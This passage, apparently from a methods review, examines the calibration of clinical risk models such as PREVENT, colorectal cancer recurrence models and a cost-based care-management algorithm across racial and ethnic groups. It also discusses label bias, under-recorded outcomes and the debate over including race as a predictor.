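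The studies agree about most groups, but not about Filipino patients. PREVENT overpredicted for them by about 6% at Kaiser, and Yan's slope of 0.77 implies much more. With 531 events among Filipino patients at Sutter, chance is an unlikely explanation. Yan and colleagues compare them with Mexican patients, who were similar in age, weight, blood pressure and diabetes but had a slope of 1.01. They conclude that something PREVENT does not measure must explain the difference in risk. That may be so, but the Kaiser result suggests that this factor is not the same in all Filipino populations. The overall figures for Asian patients, 0.84 and 0.85, do not show this disagreement.

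Neither study found that PREVENT underestimated risk in South Asian patients, although Khan and colleagues had warned that it would. At the same predicted risk, though, South Asian patients had more events than other Asian patients, which fits the reasoning behind the warning.

American statistics often put Asian and Pacific Islander people together. At Kaiser, the predicted-to-observed ratio was 0.86 (0.76 to 0.95) for Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander adults, so PREVENT underpredicted for them. Combining their 416 events with the 4,135 among Asian adults would give a ratio of about 1.15, which indicates overprediction. A doctor who saw only that figure might discount a high prediction for a Pacific Islander patient whose real risk was even higher. Jaejin An, the study's senior researcher, said in Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities*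 that a single category "misses crucial differences in risk".

Finer categories can still mislead if readers take them as fixed properties of people. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New Research Adds to Growing Evidence on Use of PREVENT Equations* (2025), a study of 7.7 million adults in Korea found good calibration for both total cardiovascular disease and ASCVD. But Korean patients in California had the largest overprediction at Kaiser. The two populations differ in diet, health care, reasons for testing and probably much else, so nobody should apply the Kaiser correction in Korea. Similarly, the kidney failure equation's error for white patients changed direction between the East Midlands and London.

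Dividing the groups further produces some very small subgroups. Sutter had 861 Puerto Rican patients, of whom 44 had an event, and their slope was 0.95 with an interval of 0.54 to 1.36. Yan and colleagues describe the slopes for Hispanic subgroups as generally close to 1, with intervals that include 1. This is informative for Mexican patients, who had 1,074 events, but not for Puerto Rican patients, because their interval is so wide. The predicted-to-observed ratio for Puerto Rican patients was 1.19, the highest of any Hispanic group. By the standard error formula from the previous section, the data are compatible with predictions that are almost 60% too high or about 10% too low.

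### The patients who are not in the results

Yan's group began with 754,584 eligible patients. They excluded 339,715 who were missing at least one predictor, usually a cholesterol or kidney test, and 53,091 who had a value outside the range that PREVENT accepts, which left fewer than half. Doctors tend to order these tests for patients who come in regularly or whose health worries them, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their patients may be less healthy than the general population.

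One reasonable defence of these exclusions is that the PREVENT calculator does not return a result if a required value is missing, so doctors can use it only for patients with complete data. But a health system that starts testing everyone will apply the equations to people unlike those in the studies. At Kaiser, the excluded members were younger and less likely to be treated for high blood pressure. Au's group thought the resulting bias was probably minimal because their main aim was to compare ethnic groups. This holds only if the exclusions changed every ethnic group in the same way, and comparing all included members with all excluded members cannot show whether they did.

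The 22,386 Sutter patients of unknown ethnicity outnumbered the Black patients nearly two to one, and their slope of 0.71 was the lowest of the six main groups. They are not an ethnic group, so their slope is not direct evidence about ethnicity. They had the shortest average follow-up, at 6.6 years, and people who have little contact with a health system probably have fewer of their illnesses and personal details recorded there. Short follow-up and under-recorded illness would both lower the slope. Some of these patients presumably belong to groups for which PREVENT overpredicts. The English kidney study left such patients out, which makes its results tidier but hides how many people the group-by-group figures don't cover.

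### Is this good calibration?

Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT "accurately predicted" events in diverse Asian and Hispanic populations. Au and colleagues report good overall calibration, with variation between Asian groups. The American Heart Association goes further in its FAQ, saying that predicted risk closely matches observed risk in all racial and ethnic groups.

PREVENT deserves the praise when compared with the older equations, the PCE. Yan and colleagues found that the PCE had slopes significantly below 1 in every group and subgroup, although it ranked patients about as well as PREVENT did. Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, tested both on 2.5 million US veterans and found slopes for ASCVD of 0.51 for the PCE and 1.15 for PREVENT. They interpret 0.51 as overprediction. If it is the same kind of slope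 as Yan's, about half as many veterans had events as the PCE predicted. They also found similar slopes across ethnic groups, which is the best evidence against a general problem, although 94% of the veterans were men.

Judged on its own, PREVENT does less well. In Yan's results for total cardiovascular disease, only the Hispanic group, out of six main groups, has an interval that includes 1. The strongest claims about PREVENT seem to come from mixing up ranking and calibration. Yan and colleagues wrote that PREVENT was slightly better at discriminating in Asian and Hispanic patients. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a review of blood pressure guidance, cites the study as showing robust discrimination and calibration across groups, with marginally better performance in Asian and Hispanic patients. Compared with Black, Hispanic or White patients, Asian patients did have a higher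 c-statistic, but PREVENT also overpredicted their risk more.

Gauen and colleagues were more critical and called the calibration of PREVENT in young adults unfair. The evidence supports them for Black members, whose ratio was 0.54. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to the equation raised it only to 0.55. Gauen and colleagues' formal test is less convincing. It first checks whether each group passes a significance test for good fit. Only Asian and Pacific Islander members passed, and they had the fewest events (143). Hispanic members, with 512 events, failed despite a ratio of 1.07, so group size probably affected the result.

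How much these errors matter depends on the risk level at which doctors start treatment. Under the 2025 blood pressure guideline, a ten-year risk of total cardiovascular disease of at least 7.5% is a reason to start medication for mildly raised blood pressure. If Au's average ratios hold at that level, a prediction of 7.5% means a true risk of about 6.4% for an Asian patient, 5.4% for a Korean patient and 8.9% for a White patient. For cholesterol, Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the 2026 guideline, which replaces the PCE with PREVENT. The guideline recommends a statin or similar drug from a ten-year ASCVD risk of 5%, and calls treatment reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion with the patient. Au's ratio for ASCVD in Chinese adults was 1.49, so a Chinese patient with a prediction of 5% would have a true risk of about 3.4%. Statins are inexpensive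 and fairly safe, so overestimating this patient's risk does less harm than missing a White or Pacific Islander patient who needs treatment.

The fuller version of PREVENT, which adds blood sugar, urine albumin and neighbourhood deprivation, lowered predictions for every group. The ratio of predicted to observed events fell from 1.18 to 0.96 for Asian adults and from 0.84 to 0.63 for White adults, so about 59% more White adults had events than predicted. Au and colleagues suggest that the extra risk factors improved calibration for Asian adults, but the general drop in predictions happened to bring their ratio near 1. The gap between the two groups grew from a factor of 1.40 to 1.52.

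Their tentative explanation is that blood sugar and urine results were missing more often for Asian adults. But in their own data, blood sugar was missing for 70% of Asian adults and 76% of White adults, and urine albumin for 78% and 82%. With so many results missing, most members' predictions relied on the equation's allowance for missing tests. A health system that switched to the full version without testing more patients would probably see the same drop.

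## Colorectal cancer recurrence models with and without race and ethnicity

PREVENT leaves race out, so its errors do not show how the equation would have performed with race included. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison for a different disease. The researchers built four versions of a model from the same patients, changing only how each version handled race and ethnicity.

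The patients were 4,230 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California who had surgery for stage I to III colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The model predicts the risk that the cancer will return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor a patient. The cancer returned in 9.5% of the 2,249 non-Hispanic White patients, 12.5% of the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients (called Asian below), 13.0% of the 937 Hispanic patients and 13.8% of the 554 Black patients.

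All four versions are Cox models:

- **Race-neutral**: clinical and demographic predictors, without race or ethnicity.
- **Race-sensitive**: the same predictors plus race and ethnicity, whose effect may vary with the stage of the cancer.
- **Interaction**: every predictor's effect may vary by group.
- **Race-stratified**: a separate model for each group.

Khor and colleagues tested the models by five-fold cross-validation. They fitted each model to four fifths of the patients, predicted risks for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every patient had a prediction from a model fitted without their data.

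### Calibration on the risk scale

The paper reports a calibration intercept, a calibration slope and calibration plots, with confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. For the race-neutral model in all patients, the intercept was 0 (−0.02 to 0.02) and the slope was 1.00 (0.85 to 1.14).

The main text does not give the scale, but the intercept's interval is too narrow for log odds. With 4,230 patients and a base rate of 11.2%, the standard error formula used for the heart transplant models gives a margin of about ±0.10, five times the published margin. Fitting a straight line to observed and predicted risks would give an interval of roughly the published width. The slopes are therefore probably on the risk scale, like the ten-point slopes in the heart studies, and they reflect errors in the level of the predictions as well as their spread.

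The race-neutral model was best calibrated for White patients and worst for Black patients, whose calibration slope was 1.51 (1.08 to 1.93). Khor and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model overpredicted risk for low-risk Black patients and underpredicted it for high-risk ones. If the average prediction for Black patients was 11.5%, close to the overall base rate, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to a true risk of about 4%, and a predicted risk of 20% to about 27%.

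The race-sensitive model had the smallest differences between groups of the four versions, and its slope for Black patients was 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45). The interaction model was calibrated less well even for the whole cohort, with an intercept of 0.02 (0.003 to 0.03) and a slope of 0.83 (0.71 to 0.97). Its slope for Asian patients was 0.58 (0.31 to 0.95). The stratified model gave similar results.

A slope of 0.58 is typical of overfitting. About 61 Asian patients had a recurrence, and about 49 of them would be in the data for any one fit. If the model used all the characteristics the paper lists, it had to estimate about 17 effects from those 49 events. Khor and colleagues also blame small groups for the fact that interactions and stratification brought no gain. With enough data, both methods would account for real differences between groups, but here they mostly added noise.

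The slope of 1.51 has a different cause. The race-neutral model ranked patients by risk most accurately among Black patients, with a c-statistic of 0.79, against 0.76 for White patients and 0.72 for Hispanic and Asian patients. The model used the same weights for every group, but its predictors separated high-risk from low-risk patients more sharply among Black patients, so its predictions for them were too moderate.

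Adding race as a simple predictor would have shifted every Black patient's linear predictor by the same amount. On the risk scale, raising the average prediction from 11.5% to 13.8% would divide the slope by about 1.2, less than half of the correction needed. The rest of the correction must come mainly from letting the effect of race vary with stage. This also changed how the model ranked Black patients, as shown by the fall in their c-statistic to 0.76.

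The sharper separation may not be a stable feature of Black patients' disease. *The Impact of Including Race and Ethnicity in Risk Prediction Models*, a 2021 conference abstract by Khor, Hahn and colleagues, reports an earlier analysis of 4,515 patients from a large integrated health system in which the c-statistic was lower for Black patients (0.66) than for White patients (0.74).

### Which recurrences the models miss

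Khor and colleagues also compared the models' errors at a risk threshold of 5%, which they set low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. Among patients whose cancer recurred, the false-negative rate is the percentage whose predicted risk was below the threshold.

| False-negative rate, % (95% interval) | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
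| Race-neutral | 3.1 (0.8 to 6.2) | 8.3 (2.1 to 15.5) | 12.0 (6.0 to 18.6) | 10.0 (2.3 to 18.8) | 7.2 |
| Race-sensitive | 7.9 (4.3 to 11.9) | 7.0 (1.8 to 13.4) | 9.2 (3.9 to 14.9) | 1.6 (−0.8 to 5.2) | 7.3 |
| Interaction | 8.1 (4.2 to 12.0) | 8.5 (2.7 to 15.2) | 10.2 (4.3 to 16.3) | 7.6 (1.3 to 15.1) | 8.6 |
| Race-stratified | 8.4 (4.6 to 12.5) | 8.3 (2.3 to 15.1) | 8.3 (3.3 to 13.9) | 9.5 (2.6 to 17.8) | 8.5 |

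The race-neutral model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. The intervals are wide, and only the interval for Hispanic patients lies almost entirely above the one for White patients.

Multiplying these rates by the approximate number of recurrences gives about 34 missed recurrences for each model. White patients accounted for 7 of the misses with the race-neutral model and 17 with the race-sensitive model, so adding race spread the misses more evenly without reducing their number. It also led to more unnecessary monitoring of minority patients. Among Asian patients without a recurrence, the share above the threshold rose from 64% to 82%.

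The stratified model had the most equal false-negative rates, with a gap of 1.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups. But the gap was small mainly because the model missed more recurrences in White patients, and it hardly helped Asian patients. Khor and colleagues warn against choosing a model on equality alone, since a model can perform equally badly for everyone.

Their net benefit figures are less favourable to the race-sensitive model than their conclusion. Net benefit, as a percentage of the maximum possible, rose from 65.7 to 67.5 for Asian patients and from 65.2 to 66.2 for Hispanic patients when the model included race. It fell from 62.7 to 60.4 for White patients and from 72.5 to 70.9 for Black patients, the group whose slope had improved most. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely scored 67.5, higher than any of the four models, so a hospital that followed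 this result would not use a model to select which Hispanic patients to monitor closely.

### How a group's intercept and slope move

An omitted predictor moves a group's calibration intercept if it is more common in that group than among other patients with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose delayed treatment doubles the odds of recurrence, affects 60% of one group and 30% of another, and is not in the model. It multiplies the average odds by 1.6 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. If the groups are equally large, the model fits the average multiplier, 1.45. The calibration intercept is ln(1.6/1.45) = +0.10 in the first group and ln(1.3/1.45) = −0.11 in the second. Adding group membership as a predictor removes both errors but does not identify their cause.

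When a predictor's effect differs by group, the calibration slope can differ too. If a model's only predictor has a coefficient of 1.0 in a large group and 1.5 in a small one, a model fitted to both groups together will have a coefficient close to 1.0. The small group's calibration slope will be close to 1.5, because a change in the predictor changes its members' log odds by about 1.5 times as much as the model predicts.

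Measurement error can create such a difference even if the predictor's true effect is the same in every group. Let X be a person's true value, measured from the group average, and let W = X + e be the recorded value, where e is random error. Some of the people with a high W have a high X, and others have an ordinary X and a large positive error. Their average X is therefore lower than their W. If X and e are normally distributed, the average is λW, where

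λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e))

If the true log odds are α + βX, then the log odds among people with a recorded value of W are approximately α + λβW. Noise has reduced the coefficient from β to λβ. A model developed where the measurement was exact uses

LP = α + βW

and a regression of this group's outcomes on LP gives a calibration slope of about λ.

If α = −3, β = 1, the true variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.5, then λ is 0.67. A person whose recorded value is 2 gets a predicted risk of 27%, but the true risk is about 16%. A person whose recorded value is −2 gets a predicted risk of 0.7%, but the true risk is about 1.3%. The predictions are too extreme because the model treats the recorded value as if it had no error.

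The error does no such damage if it is equally large everywhere. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated models with one or two predictors and varied the precision of the measurements. The slope was 1.00 when the random error was the same in the development and validation data, because the error had already weakened the fitted coefficient. The typical slope was 0.38 when the validation measurements were noisier and 3.1 when they were more precise. Adding 0.25 to every validation measurement barely changed the slope but made the calibration intercept negative, between −0.08 and −0.22.

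Ethnic groups can differ in the same way as the two datasets. A model fitted to everyone has a coefficient between those that would fit each group separately, so the slope tends to be below 1 in the group with noisier records and above 1 in the group with cleaner ones. This could explain the slope of 1.51 for Black patients at Kaiser only if their records were more accurate than other patients'.

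### Family history that predicts cancer in one group only

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked for this problem in predictions of who will first develop colorectal cancer. Many screening tools ask whether a close relative has had the disease, and the answer depends on what the family knew and whether a doctor asked. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the completeness of this information differed by race, ethnicity and language.

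Zink and colleagues used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern states between 2002 and 2009. Their sample had 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults aged 40 to 74. Within ten years, 1.5% of the Black and 1.3% of the White participants developed colorectal cancer. Yet Black participants were less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%).

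A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer in White participants (odds ratio 1.74, 1.25 to 2.38) but showed no association in Black participants (0.98, 0.72 to 1.29). *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* similarly included family history as a predictor in its model for European Americans but not in its model for African Americans.

Zink and colleagues then compared a race-blind algorithm with one that added Black race and its interaction with family history. Multiplying their published odds ratios shows where the race-blind predictions are wrong. The table gives each group's odds relative to White participants without a reported family history, other factors being equal. The race-blind column is an approximation that assumes the algorithm's average prediction is correct for the whole cohort.

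| | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no reported family history | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| White, no reported family history | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| White, reported family history | 1.58 | 1.80 |

The race-blind algorithm underpredicts for the large majority of Black participants, who reported no family history, and overpredicts for the few who did. For White participants, it overpredicts for those who reported no family history and underpredicts for those who did. In the paper's calibration plots, the race-blind algorithm likewise underpredicted for Black participants overall and overpredicted for White participants overall, and the race-adjusted algorithm was better calibrated for both groups.

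This had consequences for screening. Black participants made up 69% of the cohort but 66.1% of the people the race-blind algorithm placed in the top half of predicted risk. When the algorithm included race, they made up 74.4% of that group. The c-statistic for Black participants barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611.

Poor records probably explain less of this than the paper's title suggests. If 15% of Black participants had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported one, and the true odds ratio was 1.74, as in White participants, then about one in ten of those without a reported history would have one. That would raise their average risk by about 7% and lower the odds ratio only to about 1.62, well above the upper limit of 1.29. So some of the reported histories must also have been wrong, or family history must have mattered less in these participants for some other reason. Zink and colleagues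 got similar results when they coded the answers in other ways. They attribute the 38% higher odds among Black participants without a reported history partly to screening, access to care and environment. Their case concerns a distorted predictor, and they caution that adjusting for race may not help when the recorded outcome is biased.

### The dispute over race as a predictor

The argument for including race starts with the accuracy of individual predictions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) modelled diabetes risk in about 18,000 American adults. Among Asian patients to whom a model without race gave a risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, these patients would wrongly go untested. Adding income, insurance, waist size and family history to the model did not remove the error.

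Opponents of using race in risk models argue, as PREVENT's developers did, that race is a social category. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) discusses this objection and three others: that nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness, that using race may worsen inequities, and that it offends many people. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that prediction needs only a statistical association, and that patients who dislike the use of race may still accept it if it improves their health enough. His first point answers the first two objections fairly well, since a social category can carry information about pollution, poverty or poor care. It doesn't answer the claim that race adjustment harms patients, which has to be checked for each tool.

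Race adjustment did its clearest harm in kidney medicine. Older formulas for eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, raised Black patients' results by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. American patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, but with the adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted value had to fall to about 17. The national transplant network has since banned these formulas for listing and ordered hospitals to restore lost time. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates got back a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates then rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings before levelling off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

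Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that adjusting for race may direct attention and resources towards white patients. Defenders of race as a predictor can answer that the kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier, while the adjustment in Zink's data raised their predicted risk and would get more of them screened. The direction of the adjustment therefore matters, and Vyas and colleagues themselves ask clinicians to judge whether a correction is likely to relieve or worsen inequities.

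Good calibration is also not enough to justify including race and ethnicity in a model. A calculator for women who have had a caesarean used to give Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth. Even if those estimates matched past outcomes, the outcomes partly reflected the care the women received, and a low estimate could discourage a doctor from offering a vaginal birth.

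*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examines a model that selects people for lung cancer screening by the days of life they stand to gain. Including race raises African Americans' predicted risk of dying from lung cancer, which favours screening, but lowers their predicted life expectancy, which counts against it. Removing race would exclude many people who would benefit. The paper proposes "counterfactual eligibility", which keeps the accurate predictions but changes the eligibility rule so that groups can only gain access. It admits African Americans who narrowly missed the threshold because the model predicted they would die sooner of other causes.

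The gains from including race can also be small. When Coots and colleagues valued a screening test at $100, adding race was worth about $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per White patient and a few cents per Black or Hispanic patient. Most people got the same recommendation either way, and those whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm. Khor's small changes in net benefit fit this explanation. The explanation does not hold when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest half of Americans could have a diabetes test, the benefit of including race would be about ten times larger for minority groups.

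Sometimes developers can replace race with the factors it stands in for. UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish young children, dropped race in 2022 and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version detected infections more equally in Black and other children. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a urine test by catheter and 7 lost one. The expected value of the children's outcomes stayed almost the same, at 0.950 on the study's scale.

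Nobody has found an equally good substitute for race in predicting colorectal cancer in the southeastern cohort. When Zink and colleagues added education, household income and insurance to their analysis, family history still predicted cancer much better in White participants than in Black participants.

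## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Every calibration check described so far compares predictions with a recorded outcome and takes the record as correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm whose predictions matched the recorded outcome well for both Black and White patients, but which still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

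American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The algorithm in the study uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical costs in the following year, and it does not use race.

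The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

### Same score, same costs, different illness

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
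|---|---|---|
| Average costs in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average costs in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients cost 3 to 4% more than White patients with similar scores, so the algorithm was close to calibrated for cost in both groups. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and blood sugar, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

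This happened because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

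A comparison of selection rates would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically selected and only 12% of the patients in the study.

To measure the disadvantage, the researchers simulated a programme in which White patients just above the threshold gave up their places to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, because the simulation never gave a place to a sicker White patient below the threshold, and it used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance.

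### Retraining on other outcomes

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each algorithm, in data not used for training.

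| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all were of some use for the others. The choice of outcome made a much larger difference to who got a place. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost.

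The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible, since such programmes aim partly to save money and most competing products also predicted cost. The researchers reply that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, which is an argument for predicting avoidable cost or illness instead. A hospital wants to know who would benefit most from the programme, and neither cost, avoidable cost nor illness measures that. Using any of them assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

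Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a combination of cost and illness cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

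A hospital without a good measure of illness may still reduce the harm from predicting cost by dropping some predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, define label bias as systematic error in the recorded outcome, which also arises when rearrest stands in for crime. Using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer's group had released, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

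Past spending helps to predict future spending, but among patients with the same diagnoses it partly reflects access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a predictor out of a model that is linear in it improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other predictors held constant, the predictor is related to the true and recorded outcomes in opposite directions. In practice, the predictor's relation to the true outcome is usually unknown, because nobody has recorded that outcome.

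### What an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can hide

The calibration intercept and slope compare a model's predictions with whatever outcome the analyst chooses. If that outcome understates need in one group, the model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in every group and still direct help away from people who need it. Recalibrating to that outcome cannot fix this. Separate corrections for Black and White patients, fitted to cost, would have raised Black patients' predictions by only a few per cent, because the predicted costs were already nearly correct.

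Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, compared the algorithm's score with illness in the same synthetic data. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted patients into groups with similar characteristics. They detected no error across all patients combined, but the score underpredicted illness in the sickest groups and overpredicted it in the others. About half of the Black patients' records and a third of the White patients' records fell into groups where the score underpredicted illness.

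This accounts for only part of the racial gap. Among patients who typically had high blood pressure, the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for White patients (0.31 to 0.92). Modenesi and colleagues also trained their own models, one to predict cost and one to predict illness. The racial gap in average error was about 0.60 conditions for the cost model and 0.13 for the illness model. They acknowledge that they could find the problem only because the data included a better outcome than cost.

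### Events that nobody records

The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost is, but it also depends, to a lesser degree, on how much care a patient receives. A condition usually enters the count only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than the White patients (4.3 against 4.9). The true difference in illness was therefore probably larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

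The effect on calibration is easy to calculate. Suppose doctors record a fraction r of the events in a group and never record an event that did not happen. If a model's predictions match the records, the true risk is

true risk = predicted risk / r

If the records capture 90% of events in one group and 60% in another, a prediction of 9% corresponds to a true risk of 10% in the first group and 15% in the second. Both groups have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 when predictions are compared with the records. The intercepts would be about 0.1 and 0.5 if predictions were compared with all events and the event is rare.

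Under-recording can also make underprediction look like overprediction. Suppose two equally large groups both have a true risk of 10%, with the same recording rates as before. The recorded risks are 9% and 6%, and a model without ethnicity predicts 7.5% for everyone. The O/E ratio is 1.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so the model seems to overpredict for the second group. Recalibrating by group would lower that group's predictions to 6%, further from its true risk of 10%.

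An apparent overprediction like PREVENT's in Asian patients could in principle arise in this way, and calibration measures alone cannot rule it out. Registries seldom miss a death, so the heart transplant results are fairly safe from this problem, but a diagnosis of early heart failure depends on someone looking for it.

Sometimes people are missing from the data altogether. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, simulate two groups in which the data include 80% of the people without the event, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. At every level of risk, this changes the log odds by ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 in the first group and ln(0.25/0.8) = −1.16 in the second. A model that fits both groups perfectly in these data has a calibration slope of 1 in the full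 population, but intercepts of +0.47 and +1.16. A prediction of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 29% in the first group and 44% in the second. If the chance of being missing depended on the event but not on the group, the error would be the same in both.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Doctors treat patients with a high predicted risk, so a prediction can also change the outcome that analysts later use to check it. Successful treatment makes the model seem to overpredict, as with the statins in the heart studies. When one group gets more treatment than another, the size of the apparent error differs between them. The table assumes that the model predicts the risk without treatment exactly, and that treatment halves that risk.

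| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 20% | 20% |
| True risk without treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Patients treated | 80% | 40% |
| Observed risk | 12% | 16% |
| Apparent calibration intercept | −0.61 | −0.27 |

The model looks worse for group A only because group A had better care. If a hospital recalibrated the model to these outcomes, it would lower predictions for both groups, and some patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk down.

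Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with the outcome that each person would have had without treatment, which they write as Y⁰. For people in group z, the counterfactual discrepancy is

δ⁰(z) = mean of (Y⁰ − predicted risk) in group z

Like the calibration intercept, it is positive when the model underpredicts, but it is a difference in probability rather than in log odds. In the table it is 0 for both groups. The ordinary version, which uses the observed outcome instead of Y⁰, is −8 percentage points for group A and −4 for group B.

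Nobody observes Y⁰ for a treated patient, so the analyst has to estimate it. Neher and Wolfson use a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models. One predicts the outcome from the characteristics of untreated patients and gives an estimated untreated risk, m. The other estimates the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives treatment, e. In the standard form of the estimator, with D = 1 for treated patients and D = 0 for the rest,

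estimate of Y⁰ = m + (1 − D) / (1 − e) × (Y − m)

For a treated patient, the second term is 0, so the estimate is m. For an untreated patient, the formula adds the difference between the actual outcome and m, scaled up to account for similar patients who were treated.

The estimate is right on average if either model is right. Suppose the true untreated risk is 20%, doctors treat 60% of patients, and the outcome model wrongly gives m = 10%. Treated patients get an estimate of 0.10. Untreated patients get 0.10 + 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.35 if they have the event and 0.10 − 2.5 × 0.1 = −0.15 if they do not, for an average of 0.35. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20, which matches the true risk even though some individual estimates fall outside the range 0 to 1.

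The method needs some untreated patients at every level of risk. If doctors treated everyone above a threshold, the data would not show what happens to those patients without treatment. The method also assumes that the data include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, but doctors often act on impressions that they do not write down. Neher and Wolfson apply the method to a trial that assigned heart attack patients at random to one of two clot-dissolving drugs, counting those who received the older drug as untreated. Because doctors did not choose the drug, this example does not test how well the method works when their unrecorded impressions affect treatment.

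The care-management programme's effect on patients' health measures probably doesn't explain the results, because Obermeyer and colleagues checked for such an effect and ruled out a large one.

Neher and Wolfson also developed the "unfairness tree" to find poorly served groups that nobody specified in advance. It repeatedly splits patients by the characteristic that best separates those with different model errors, so the resulting groups can be defined by combinations such as age and blood pressure.

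### When a difference between groups points to the model

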